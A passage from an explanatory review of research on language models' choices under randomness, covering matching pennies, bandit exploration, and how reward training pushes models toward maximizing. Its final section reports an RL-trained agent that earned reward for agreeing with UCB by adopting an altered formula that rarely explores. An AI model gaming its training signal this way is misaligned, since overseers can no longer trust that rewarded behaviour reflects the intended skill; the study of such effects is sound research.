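| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

With the tool, all six models matched the stated probabilities about as closely as the experiment could measure. They understood the instruction and could apply a threshold to a number, so they had only been missing a source of randomness. The tool is a simple and apparently complete fix when the developer already knows the right probabilities, but it's less reliable when the model has to recognize that it should randomize.

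### A game that punishes predictable choices

Foster tested that in *matching pennies*, a game in which two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. One wants the choices to match and the other wants them to differ. One version has these payoffs:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $80, Column $10 | Row $10, Column $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row $10, Column $20 | Row $20, Column $10 |

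In *equilibrium*, neither player can gain by changing strategy. Row plays Top half the time, which gives Column an average of $15 from either choice. Column plays Left one time in eight, which gives Row an average of $18.75 from either choice. The $80 prize affects how often Column should play Left but not how often Row should play Top. If Row played Top every time, Column could play Right and earn $20, a third more than in equilibrium.

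When the models reasoned without the tool, they played Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of games with this ratio of prizes. In an earlier experiment by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, 96 percent of the human players chose Top. In a sample of traces that Foster read, Gemma and Qwen correctly calculated the equilibrium mixture every time and then gave reasons for choosing a single action.

This reasoning has some merit. The prompt described a single game and didn't mention randomizing, and if Column plays the equilibrium strategy, Row loses nothing by playing Top. But when many users give the same model the same decision, an opponent who has seen some of its choices can predict the others, even if each user plays only once.

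To estimate how much an opponent could gain, Foster split the replies to each prompt in half, using one half to find the opponent's best response and the other to calculate how much that response would earn. The gains in the table are percentages of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all versions of the game. The middle columns show how often each model played Top when the largest prize was eight times the base prize.

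| Model | Top, no tool (%) | Top, with tool (%) | Opponent's gain, no tool (%) | Opponent's gain, with tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0 | 55.0 | 25.8 | −1.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5 | 58.3 | 23.6 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9 | 78.1 | 15.9 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 24.1 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4 | 73.7 | 21.5 | 3.9 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9 | 52.8 | 56.2 | 13.7 |

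Even with the tool available, an informed opponent could gain about 4 to 14 percent against four of the models. The gains against Haiku and Luna weren't statistically distinguishable from zero. For Luna, this is weak evidence that it can't be exploited, because its estimate is almost the same as Qwen's but comes from a smaller sample. These calculations also assume the opponent knows which model and prompt it faces. Foster didn't test whether a real opponent could learn to exploit the models during play.

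Some models remained predictable because they rarely used the tool when they needed it. Gemma requested a number in 98 percent of decisions when the game was symmetric, but in only 7 percent when Row had a larger prize for one action. Nemotron usually requested a number but randomized with the wrong probabilities. As Column, it played Left about 31 percent of the time instead of 12.5 percent.

A model can also choose an action at close to its equilibrium rate without deliberately randomizing. Without the tool, Haiku played Left as Column in 17 percent of games with the largest prize. In the traces Foster read, it chose Right in some replies because Right had the larger share in the equilibrium mixture, and Left in others because the two players would earn more in total. That variation gives an opponent less to exploit, but it depends on how the model happens to break a tie and can't be relied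 on in another game.

### Why failure to mix isn't skilled maximizing

Foster's prompt asked Gemma for a mixture of letters and offered nothing for choosing the likelier one. Always choosing the likelier letter, as a maximizer would, was therefore an error. Foster contrasts Gemma's choices with the human tendency to match probabilities, but that tendency comes from experiments in which people predicted outcomes, so the contrast doesn't show that Gemma would predict better than people do.

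The task with stated probabilities also leaves out most of what makes maximizing hard. A player in the coin game has to estimate the odds from past outcomes, realize that their order doesn't matter and resist the idea that tails is due. Here the model only has to find the larger of two numbers in the prompt.

With three options, models don't consistently choose the most likely one. In one of Yang and Zhang's experiments, the prompt gave "0" a probability of 50 percent, "1" a probability of 40 percent and "2" a probability of 10 percent. The share of replies that were "0" ranged from none to all, depending on the model.

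Choosing the more likely answer can also defeat a goal that the model has understood. Yang and Zhang described a problem from genetics in which a fragment of genetic material fits genes A and B equally well. Of the fragments that fit only one gene, 1,000 came from A and 1,500 from B, and the prompt asked for final counts that reflected how active each gene was. Five models correctly worked out that they should assign such fragments to A 40 percent of the time, but then almost always chose B. If 1,000 ambiguous fragments all went to B, A's share of the total would fall from 40 to 29 percent.

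A better test of maximizing would make the less likely outcome the more valuable one to predict. Suppose the same coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, but a correct prediction of heads earns one point and a correct prediction of tails earns three. Predicting heads earns 0.7 points on average and predicting tails earns 0.9, so a model trying to earn points should always predict tails. A model that picks the more likely outcome would still predict heads.

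## Learning from random rewards in bandit tasks

In the experiments described so far, the prompt either stated the odds or listed past outcomes. A player in a bandit task starts with neither and learns about an option only by choosing it. This makes a low rate of choosing the best option harder to interpret. The player may be probability matching, exploring sensibly, stuck on an option that did well early, or drawn to whichever option the prompt lists first.

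### Three standard rules

Researchers usually compare models with simple algorithms. One of these, the *greedy rule*, tries every option once and then always chooses the one with the highest average reward so far. In the earlier regret example, machine A gives a point with probability 0.7 and machine B with probability 0.3. The probability that A gives nothing on its first pull and B gives a point is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A's average is then zero and B's stays above zero, so the greedy player never pulls A again. In those 9 percent of games, it earns an average of 0.4 fewer points per round for the rest of the game than it would by pulling A.

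An *upper confidence bound* rule (UCB) avoids this by adding a bonus for options it has rarely tried. After t rounds, a common version chooses the option with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where n is the number of times the player has chosen that option. Suppose A has paid 7 times in 10 pulls and B 3 times in 10. The bonuses are equal, so the rule chooses A. Each further pull of A shrinks A's bonus, while B's slowly grows. If A's average stays at 0.7, the rule pulls A 25 more times and then tries B again. Its choices aren't random, since the same history always leads to the same choice (apart from ties).

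*Thompson sampling* does choose at random. It keeps a probability distribution over each option's unknown success rate θ. If every rate is equally plausible at the start, the distribution after s successes and f failures is Beta(s+1, f+1), with a density proportional to

θˢ(1−θ)ᶠ

In each round, the algorithm draws one value from each option's distribution and chooses the option with the highest draw. It therefore chooses A with probability

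P(θ_A > θ_B, given the results so far)

With 7 successes in 10 pulls for A and 3 in 10 for B, the distributions are Beta(8, 4) and Beta(4, 8), and the probability that A is better is 95.7 percent. Thompson sampling chooses A with that probability, while a probability matcher would choose it only 70 percent of the time. If B had instead paid 6 times in 10, Thompson sampling would choose A 67 percent of the time, even though A's record is the same. After 70 successes in 100 pulls for A and 30 in 100 for B, it would almost always choose A. As evidence accumulates, Thompson sampling's share of choices for A approaches 100 percent while a matcher's stays near 70 percent, so the two are easiest to tell apart late in a game.

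### Suffix failures and uniform choice

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) introduced two ways to diagnose poor exploration in language models. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a game with five buttons. One button gave a reward with probability 0.6, and each of the others did so with probability 0.4. Most games lasted 100 rounds. A bad strategy can do well by luck over so few rounds, so they looked at the models' choices as well as their rewards.

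Krishnamurthy and colleagues looked for two kinds of failure. In a *suffix failure*, the model never chooses the best button again after some round. They counted the runs in which the model didn't choose it at all in the second half. In a *uniform-like failure*, the model keeps choosing all the buttons about equally often. They measured this by the share of choices that went to the least-used button.

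The table shows some of the results for 100 rounds. The last column rescales the median reward so that 0 is the expected reward from always choosing a worse button and 100 is the expected reward from always choosing the best one. Each GPT-4 row comes from only ten runs.

| Player | Suffix failures (% of runs) | Least-used button (% of choices) | Median reward (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1 | 6 | 47 |
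| UCB | 2 | 4 | 55 |
| Greedy rule | 48 | 1 | 40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, temperature 0 | 50 | 1 | 63 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, temperature 1 | 40 | 1 | 70 |
| GPT-4, stating a probability for each button | 0 | 8 | 33 |
| GPT-4, with hint, summary and reasoning | 0 | 7 | 47 |

The basic prompt gave GPT-4 a list of past rounds and had it answer without reasoning. GPT-4 abandoned the best button in about half of the runs, yet its median reward was higher than that of UCB or Thompson sampling. Some runs happened to settle on the best button early and did very well, while others rarely chose it. In a longer test of 500 rounds, more than 60 percent of runs were suffix failures, and the model's average reward was well below that of both algorithms.

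Probability matching can't explain these failures. A player who chose the five buttons in proportion to their success rates would choose the best one 27 percent of the time, and would have about a one in eight million chance of missing it for 50 rounds in a row. The greedy rule fails about as often as GPT-4 did, but it doesn't explain GPT-4's early lock-in either, because GPT-4 chose the button with the highest average so far in only 52 percent of rounds. It often stayed for long stretches with a button that had done worse so far than another.

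When GPT-4 instead stated a probability for each button and a program made the draw, the suffix failures disappeared, but the model spread its choices too widely. Its median reward corresponds to choosing the best button about a third of the time. The matcher would choose it 27 percent of the time, and ten runs are too few to distinguish the two on reward alone. However, the model chose its least-used button only 8 percent of the time, whereas a matcher would choose its least-used button about 14 percent of the time in a game of this length. These runs look more like a weak preference that didn't strengthen with experience than like matching.

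Only one combination of prompt and model succeeded. It used GPT-4 with a hint about balancing exploration and exploitation, a summary of each button's pulls and average reward, and an instruction to reason step by step. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, its suffix failure rate was 3 percent, compared with 12 percent when the prompt listed the rounds instead of summarizing them. That is about one run compared with five, a difference that could easily be chance, so more experiments are needed to show whether summaries help.

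### Sticking with one of two options

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) used a simpler game with many more runs. In the game, a space explorer looks for gold on planet X or planet Y. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 played 200 runs of 100 trials under each combination of payoffs and sampling settings. Each answer had to be a single token, so the models couldn't reason before answering.

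In one condition, both planets gave a reward 25 percent of the time. Averaged over all runs, the models' choices looked balanced. DeepSeek split its choices 50–50 at one setting, and even Gemini's most uneven average was 61–39. People in an earlier experiment averaged 49–51. But at temperature 0, in at least 90 percent of each model's runs, the model chose the same planet at least 80 times out of 100.

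Probability matching fits the models' average choices but not their individual runs. A player who chose each planet at random half the time would produce a run this one-sided about once in a billion runs. Win-stay, lose-shift fits no better, because a player following it would leave a planet after every failure, and at temperature 0 the models left after only 3 to 9 percent of failures.

Position bias explains part of the behavior. The models almost always visited X first, and the prompt also mentioned X first. But DeepSeek favored each planet in about half of its runs, whereas a fixed preference for X would have made X the favorite in nearly all of them. Position seems to have determined the first choice, and early luck seems to have determined much of what followed. Sticking with one planet did not reduce the models' expected rewards, because both planets were equally rewarding, but the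 models could only have learned this by trying both.

In the other condition, X gave a reward 75 percent of the time and Y 25 percent. At temperature 0, the models chose X on 95 to 98 percent of trials, which is closer to maximizing than to probability matching, where they would have chosen X 75 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues describe this as rigid because the models rarely tried Y again, but trying Y has little value once a player has good evidence that the odds are fixed and X is better. A more serious problem is that X was also the planet the models tended to visit first, so a model that ignored the rewards and always answered X would have scored perfectly. Running the same game with Y as the better planet would show how much the models had learned from the rewards.

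Gemini at temperature 2 came closest to matching in this condition. It chose X 65 percent of the time and switched planets after 51 percent of failures and 32 percent of successes. A player who picked X at random on 65 percent of trials would switch after about 54 percent of failures and 40 percent of successes, so random sampling accounts for most of this pattern. The reported score is puzzling because Gemini should have found gold about 57 times per run with those choices, but it found gold only 50 times. Around 2 percent of answers were invalid, which explains only about one of the missing finds.

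#### A parameter at its ceiling

Wang and colleagues also fitted the choices with a learning model. After each visit, the value V of the chosen planet moves toward the reward r (1 for gold and 0 for nothing) at a learning rate A:

V ← V + A(r − V)

The probability of choosing Y next is

1 / (1 + exp(−τ(V_Y − V_X)))

where τ is the inverse of a softmax temperature, so a higher τ means that the player chooses the planet with the higher value more reliably. Wang and colleagues limited τ to at most 5, and in almost every condition the estimate came out above 4.98. They interpret this as genuine determinism. An estimate pressed against its limit shows only that the data favored a value at least that high.

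The limit also prevents the equation from explaining the persistence. Suppose a model stays on a planet that gives a reward 25 percent of the time and still assigns the other planet its starting value of zero. The values differ by about 0.25, and with τ at its limit of 5, the equation predicts that the model stays on only 78 percent of trials. The language models stayed far more often. They may have been more sensitive to small differences in value than the limit allowed, or they may have tended to repeat their last choice regardless of the reward. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an equation with a separate term for repetition could distinguish between these explanations.

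### When the options have meaningful names

Outside the laboratory, options usually have names that suggest which is better. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested how such names affect exploration. Each game lasted ten turns and had three options, which paid 75, 50 and 25 points on average. In some games the names were random strings, such as "f4tjo5", and in others they were words like "Highest" and "Lowest". These words either matched the payoffs or had the best and worst swapped.

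In the main experiments, each option always gave its average reward, so one try was enough to learn its value. A player who tries all three and then stays with the best has a regret of 25 + 50 = 75 points, or 15 percent of the maximum possible. The table shows average regret over ten games, as a percentage of this maximum, when the prompt described the task as a bandit problem.

| Model | Random strings | Helpful ranks | Misleading ranks |
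|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 0 | 79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 29 | 4 | 79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 15 | 13 | 27 |

When the options had misleading names, Qwen and OLMo usually chose "Highest", received 25 points and kept choosing it. They settled on it because of the names, before they had any evidence about the other options. Position bias can't explain this, because the experimenters shuffled the options for each game, and bad luck in the early rounds can't either, because the rewards weren't random.

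Gemini mostly ignored the names in this version, but in a clothing recommendation task where the names suggested what would suit the weather, misleading payoffs raised its regret to 56 percent. Gemini is also hard to compare with Qwen and OLMo, since it could reason at any length and they had a limit of 150 tokens.

The sign of the rewards also mattered. When Austin and colleagues changed the payoffs to −25, −50 and −75, Qwen's regret with misleading ranks fell from 79 to 17 percent, although the differences between the options stayed the same. Qwen apparently settled for a positive reward but took a negative one as a sign that something better might be available. Warning Qwen about misleading names and telling it to explore reduced its regret to about 25 percent. When the names were helpful, the same instructions raised its regret from zero to 17 percent, because it tried options it could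 have skipped.

These results also suggest some caution about position bias, since the planets X and Y differed in both label and order. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) separated the two by numbering the options in reverse in a task where models picked an answer from a long list. The models still favored options listed early, so the order mattered more than the numbers. In a song-choosing experiment in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people favored early positions far more than most of the models did.

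### Gathering evidence and judging it

In an ordinary bandit task, a poor choice can come from gathering the wrong evidence or from drawing the wrong conclusion. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated these steps in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. In their task, one of four buttons shows red 90 percent of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some unavailable in each round, and then names the biased one. Only this final answer earns points, so the presses serve only to gather evidence.

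The best possible player names the right button in about 68 percent of games. Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often an ideal judge would have been right after seeing a given player's results. The *sampling loss* is how far this rate falls below 68 percent, and it measures the effect of the player's choice of evidence. The *inference loss* is how far the player's own success rate falls below the ideal judge's.

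Eight models played with both low and high reasoning effort. More reasoning cut their inference loss by an average of 10.9 percentage points but their sampling loss by only 3.0. Sampling loss had less room to improve, but it also fell by a smaller proportion, little more than a third compared with about four fifths for inference loss. The 46 people who completed the experiment lost more through inference (5.8 points) than through sampling (1.5), while the models with extended reasoning lost more through sampling (5.1) than through inference (2.9).

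The best way to gather evidence in this task is greedy, which means always pressing the available button that is most likely to be the biased one. This works well because the biased button so rarely shows green. A single green result cuts the odds that a button is the biased one to a fifth, so a wrong candidate soon loses its lead. The models didn't test their best candidate often enough. At low effort, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost without regard to the evidence. This is the opposite of lock-in, and advice to explore more could have made it worse.

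#### Matching beliefs instead of rewards

Guiomar and colleagues also measured whether players' final answers matched or maximized. If p is the probability that a given button is the biased one, their model makes the chance of naming it proportional to

p^κ

when the player remembers all the evidence equally well and has no favorite button. Suppose the evidence gives one button a probability of 70 percent and the others 10 percent each. At κ = 1, the player names the leading button 70 percent of the time, which matches the probability that it is the right answer. At κ = 2, the share rises to 94 percent, and at very high values the player maximizes. At κ = 0, the player ignores the evidence and names each button a quarter of the time.

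The weakest models had κ values near zero, so they weren't even matching. Extended reasoning generally raised κ, moving the models toward maximizing, and helped them weigh old and new evidence more evenly. In one game, the evidence switched from favoring button C to favoring button A around the eleventh round. The open model gpt-oss-20b switched to A when run with high reasoning effort but stayed with C at low effort. A single game is weak evidence, but it shows how a model can get stuck on a belief as well as on a choice.

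### Comparisons with human play

Human exploration has a random and a directed part. *Random exploration* means that choices vary without regard to what the player knows, and *directed exploration* means choosing an option because its value is uncertain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, estimated both by giving each option k a score

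β × (Q_k + φS_k + ρR_k)

and converting the scores to probabilities with a softmax. Q is the option's estimated value and S is the uncertainty of that estimate. R is 1 if the player chose the option last time and 0 otherwise. A higher φ means more directed exploration, a lower β means more random choice, and ρ captures the habit of repeating a choice, which the equation of Wang and colleagues lacked.

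In a game with two options and ten rounds, small models that answered immediately showed little directed exploration, while 45 people showed a clear tendency toward it. Letting the models reason first increased their directed exploration, in some cases beyond the human level. But all players did well, and the best and worst scores differed by roughly the amount lost through one wrong choice, so differences in strategy hardly affected the score.

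A second game had four options whose payoffs drifted over 300 rounds. The 31 people had the lowest regret, and the models without reasoning did much worse. Estimates of φ were mostly negative for the models, meaning they avoided options they knew little about, so they could miss one that had improved. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 came closer to people and beat the standard algorithms. Those algorithms assume fixed payoffs, though, so they are a weak baseline for this game.

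In other tasks, models did better than people. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 120 people on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks. Two decks give large rewards but lose money in the long run, and the other two give smaller rewards but are profitable. All five models chose the profitable decks more often than people did. In the last ten rounds, people divided their choices about evenly between the two profitable decks, whereas each model favored one of them. This resembles the one-sided runs with equal planets, but it did not reduce the models' expected winnings, because the two decks had the same expected return.

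Li and colleagues also gave models and people a task with visible odds, in which a coin was hidden in one of ten red or blue boxes. The models bet on the more common color almost every time, even when the split was only six to four. People chose the less common color more often than the models did, especially when the split was close. So models can maximize better than people when they know the odds and the goal is to earn points, and their trouble in bandit tasks comes mainly from having to learn the odds.

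### What changes the results

*Model size* matters less than one might expect. In *TextBandit* (2025), a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters chose the best option 89 percent of the time, but the 8-billion version did so only 38 percent of the time. The larger model kept trying to reason when the experiment called for answers without reasoning, so the result may reflect the format more than ability. Austin and colleagues found too little exploration in two 8-billion-parameter models, while Qwen3-14B did about as well as Qwen3-32B. Across 19 open models tested by Guiomar and colleagues, size explained 9 percent of the variation in success, while the type of model (one that answers immediately, writes out some steps or has training in extended reasoning) explained 86 percent. The reasoning models were also generally newer, so other improvements may have contributed.

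None of these experiments tested the strongest models available in late 2026. The newest model tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, is small, and it explored well when the names were uninformative. GPT-4's high failure rates are therefore poor estimates for current models.

Reasoning usually helps, but it doesn't guarantee enough exploration. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini stopped exploring too early, while several models without reasoning kept choosing at random for too long. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports a similar problem in search tasks, where models that could reason still did worse than simple strategies that explored first and exploited later. In one of these tasks, Qwen2.5-7B often spent most of its remaining tries near the first good point it found.

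Temperature had little effect on how much the models explored in Zhang and colleagues' tests, as we would expect if each choice was already nearly certain.

*The form of the history* can change the model's strategy. When Austin and colleagues gave Qwen each option's average instead of a list of past rewards, its regret with random names fell from 38 to 15 percent in a farming version of the game. Horowitz and Plonsky also compared formats, in another of their tasks with both payoffs visible. Option A always paid nothing, while B usually cost a point but paid 10 points one time in ten. In an ordinary chat, GPT-4o mini chose B 49 percent of the time, and 92 percent of its choices fitted win-stay, lose-shift. Since A never paid and B seldom did, a model following that rule would switch after nearly every round. When each prompt repeated the full history, the model chose B 33 percent of the time,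 and only 44 percent of its choices fitted the rule. The near-even split in the chat format came mostly from alternating between the options, a pattern that neither matching nor indifference would produce.

The *horizon*, or number of rounds left, affects how much a player should explore, because information is worth more when there is more time to use it. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) reproduced, in a dataset of 1,392 people, the established finding that people do more of both kinds of exploration when more choices remain. Testing models on longer games mainly reveals failures that short games hide, as GPT-4's 500-round test did, but it can also reveal success. When Zhang and colleagues extended their two-option game from 10 to 300 rounds, the models with the most reasoning had about as little regret as UCB.

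## What reinforcement learning does to choices under random reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes choices and receives rewards, and a training program adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded choices more likely. The weights stayed the same in the bandit experiments above, where rewards appeared in the prompt. In theory, this training should turn a probability matcher into a maximizer, even when the rewards depend partly on luck.

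### Why rewards favor maximizing

Suppose a model predicts tosses of the 70 percent coin and earns a point for each correct prediction. Let π be its probability of predicting heads, and let z be the difference between its scores for "heads" and "tails". *Policy gradient*, the basic method of reward training, samples a prediction and changes z in proportion to the reward times the slope of that prediction's log probability. The slope is 1−π for heads and −π for tails. Heads predictions are right 70 percent of the time and tails predictions 30 percent, so the expected change in z is proportional to

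π × 0.7 × (1−π) + (1−π) × 0.3 × (−π) = π(1−π)(0.7 − 0.3)

For any two options, the expected step is π(1−π) times the difference between their mean rewards. It always shifts probability toward the better option and shrinks to zero only as π approaches 0 or 1.

Training on text instead settles at probability matching, because its expected change in z is proportional to 0.7 − π, which is zero at π = 0.7, the same balance point as in Estes's learning rule. The table compares the two expected steps.

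| Probability of predicting heads (%) | Step when training on text | Step when training on rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.20 | +0.100 |
| 70 | 0 | +0.084 |
| 90 | −0.20 | +0.036 |
| 99 | −0.29 | +0.004 |

Reward training slows as the model nears certainty. If each update changes z by a tenth of the amount in the last column, a model needs about 90 updates to go from 50 to 70 percent heads, 240 more to reach 90 percent, and about 2,400 more to reach 99 percent. A model that predicts heads 85 percent of the time may therefore not have finished training. A model that starts at 1 percent heads also learns very slowly, because it rarely picks the better option.

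When a tails prediction happens to be right, the update makes the model more likely to predict tails again. If the updates are small and numerous, the effects of luck largely cancel out, and the difference in mean reward determines which prediction the model comes to favor.

Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, trained small models under conditions close to those in this derivation. They used a single math problem, sampled one answer per update and gave a reward of 1 if it was correct. In five runs with a Llama model, the probability of a correct answer rose from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent over roughly 200 updates. Their task was easier than the coin game because a correct answer always earned the reward.

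The same experiments also show a limit of the derivation. When Hu and colleagues gave 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, training became unstable and accuracy on other problems dropped sharply. The difference in reward was still 1, so the expected step under the formula is the same. But the formula applies only when there are two options, so that making one less likely makes the other more likely. A model that writes free text can instead move from one wrong answer to another.

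### The pull of the starting model

With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the program maximizes the mean reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. If the starting model chooses option a with probability π_ref(a), the best trained model chooses it with probability proportional to

π_ref(a) × exp(mean reward of a / β)

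For the coin, this means multiplying the starting odds of heads by exp(0.4/β). If a model starts at 70 percent heads, or odds of 7 to 3, the odds rise to about 3.5 to 1 (78 percent) with β = 1 and about 127 to 1 (99 percent) with β = 0.1. The table gives the percentage of heads predictions for three starting points.

| β | Starting at 30 | Starting at 50 | Starting at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 | 51 | 71 |
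| 1 | 39 | 60 | 78 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 69 | 84 |
| 0.1 | 96 | 98 | 99 |

With β = 0.5 and an even start, the trained model looks like a probability matcher for moderately biased coins. It predicts heads 60 percent of the time for a 60 percent coin, 69 percent for a 70 percent coin and 77 percent for an 80 percent coin. It is further from matching at more extreme odds, predicting heads only 83 percent of the time for a 90 percent coin. Reward training can therefore produce near-matching, but only if the penalty is strong compared with the rewards. With a weak penalty or none, the model nearly maximizes.

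This partly explains the loss of variety that Jang and colleagues measured after post-training, although some of that loss came from training on example answers, which involves no rewards. The training method can add to the loss. Many developers use *GRPO* (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. According to *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026), GRPO pushes token probabilities toward certainty even in answers that remain wrong. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained with GRPO to state the probabilities of random outcomes became overconfident, and traced this to the step that divides by the spread of rewards within the group.

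### Correct reasoning followed by the wrong choice

The derivation covers a single choice with fixed odds. In a bandit task with unknown odds, the strategy with the highest expected reward includes some exploration, so training on whole games could in principle teach a model to explore.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on button games of 50 rounds. When there were ten buttons, the smallest model tried an average of 40 percent of them with reasoning, and the larger two tried 65 percent. Without reasoning, all three tried only about 25 percent. The models mostly stopped trying new buttons after the first ten rounds and favored whichever had given the best rewards so far.

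The smallest model also copied the most frequent choice in its history. Schmied and colleagues wrote histories of random choices, then repeated the last choice up to 100 times. After many repetitions, the 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96 percent of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14 percent of the time, but was still greedy. An experimenter who measured only how often a model repeats a choice could mistake this copying for a learned preference.

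To separate knowledge from action, they asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each button's score and then choose accordingly. In 87 percent of its reasoning traces, the model's calculations gave the highest score to the right button. Yet after these correct calculations, it chose that button only 21 percent of the time. In 58 percent of cases it made the greedy choice instead, which the experimenters defined as the button with the highest score among those already tried. (The paper's introduction puts this figure at 64 percent.)

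Under this definition, the greedy choice can differ from the correct one only if the button with the highest score is still untried. Most of the gap therefore came from the model failing to press an untried button even when its own calculation gave that button the highest score. When the experimenters had the agent try every button at the start, the 27-billion-parameter model's regret came close to UCB's, so the model could use the evidence once it was available. The gap doesn't show that the model generally ignores its reasoning.

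The cups players showed a similar gap when they picked maximizing as the better strategy and then did something else, but the model was following an algorithm it had just written down.

#### What training changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models on rewards from many such games. They credited each choice with the rewards that came after it in the same game, so the models could learn to try new buttons even when the benefit came later. Regret fell for both models. The 2-billion model tried fewer of the ten buttons after 10,000 updates, but after 30,000 it tried about 12 percentage points more of them than before training. Perhaps it learned to repeat a rewarding choice before it learned that a better one might exist, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

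Training also reduced copying. When a choice had been repeated no more than ten times, the share of responses that copied the most frequent button fell from 70 to 35 percent. Copying remained common after many repetitions.

Giving models an extra point for each untried button they pressed raised coverage further, from about 50 to 70 percent, and lowered regret. A model trained without reasoning barely matched an untrained model that reasoned before choosing. Models trained on examples of UCB's choices had about as little regret as UCB itself.

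### Agents that do better and give up sooner

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, looked more closely at the strategies that training produces. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on games of 50 rounds and tested them on games of 300 rounds. The main comparison used five options, each with normally distributed rewards. The prompt listed how often the model had chosen each option and each option's average reward. Training did not penalize the model for diverging from the starting model.

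Researchers trained four kinds of agent. The first learned from the rewards in the game. The second received a reward based on the true mean of the option it chose, scaled from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, which removed luck from the training signal. The third earned a point whenever its choice matched the one made by the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. The fourth received no rewards and learned to imitate written UCB calculations.

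The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter versions did in 64 test games. The final column gives the share of games with a suffix failure, counted here from round 50 onward.

| Player | Best option, 300 rounds (% of choices) | Highest average so far, first 50 rounds (% of choices) | Suffix failures (% of games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 72 | 90 | 25.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 79 | 67 | 0 |
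| UCB | 81 | 83 | 3.1 |
| Qwen before training | 63 | 49 | 0 |
| Trained on game rewards | 80 | 78 | 1.6 |
| Trained on true means | 81 | 84 | 3.1 |
| Trained to agree with UCB | 86 | 85 | 7.8 |
| Trained on written UCB calculations | 81 | 84 | 6.2 |

The trained agents had regret comparable to that of the standard algorithms, but they gave up on the best option more often than the untrained model, which never did. These rates are based on very few games. The 7.8 percent rate is five games out of 64, compared with two for UCB, and that difference could easily be chance. The evidence for a difference from the untrained model is somewhat stronger, because all four kinds of training raised the rate.

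The untrained model's lack of suffix failures is also weak evidence that it chooses well. It chose the option with the highest average in only about half of the early rounds, and a player who spreads choices widely will rarely neglect any option for 250 rounds. A player choosing at random would have no suffix failures either, but would do badly.

The individual games give better evidence of a change in strategy. Before training, the share of choices going to the best option varied from game to game around one typical value. After training, the agents chose the best option almost always in some games and hardly ever in others.

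Models can show this split without any training on bandit games. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model repeatedly passed arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, one correct 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. Across 30 runs of 50 rounds each, GPT-4, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B tended to choose the better helper either nearly every time or almost never. The same Qwen model spread its choices in the five-option game before training, so the game and the prompt also matter. Choi and colleagues didn't compare models before and after training, so their results can't show whether reinforcement learning made GPT-5 greedy.

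#### A confidence bonus that stops growing

The agent trained to agree with UCB did so by learning a different formula. UCB, in the version that served as its teacher, chooses the option with the highest value of

average reward + C × √(ln t / n)

where t counts rounds, n counts choices of that option and C is 0.5. In 98 percent of its reasoning traces, the trained agent instead mentioned

average reward + C × √(ln(n+1) / n)

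The change removes the reason to return to a neglected option. The original bonus for such an option rises with t until the player tries it again, whereas the altered bonus stays fixed until then.

Suppose that by round 50 the best option has by chance averaged only 0.2 over 3 tries, while a worse one has averaged 0.6 over 40. UCB scores the best option 0.2 + 0.57 = 0.77 and the worse one 0.6 + 0.16 = 0.76, so the agent tries the best option again. The altered formula scores them 0.54 and 0.75. The best option's score then stays at 0.54, and the agent won't return to it while the worse option's average stays above 0.54.

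Chen and colleagues attribute the change to how rarely UCB explores. In the first 50 rounds, the length of a training game, UCB chose the option with the highest average 83 percent of the time, so an agent rewarded for agreeing with UCB can earn most of the reward by always choosing that option. Early in training, the agent wrote the correct formula but often made arithmetic mistakes, so an easier rule that usually agreed with UCB may have earned more reward. When the agent departed from its altered formula, it chose the option with the highest average more than 86 percent of the time.

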